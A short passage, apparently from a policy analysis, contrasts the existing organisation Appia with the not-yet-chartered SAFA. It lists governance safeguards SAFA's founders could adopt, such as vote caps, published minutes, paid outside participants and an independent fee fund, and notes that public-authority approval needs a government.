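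Appia already has working groups, so its members would have to accept new limits on rules they are now using. SAFA's founders have not announced a charter, so they could still write most of these safeguards into one before any lab has a position to defend. They could cap their own votes, publish minutes, pay outsiders to take part and put their fees into a fund they don't control. They could not add approval by a public authority on their own, because a government would have to agree to provide it.
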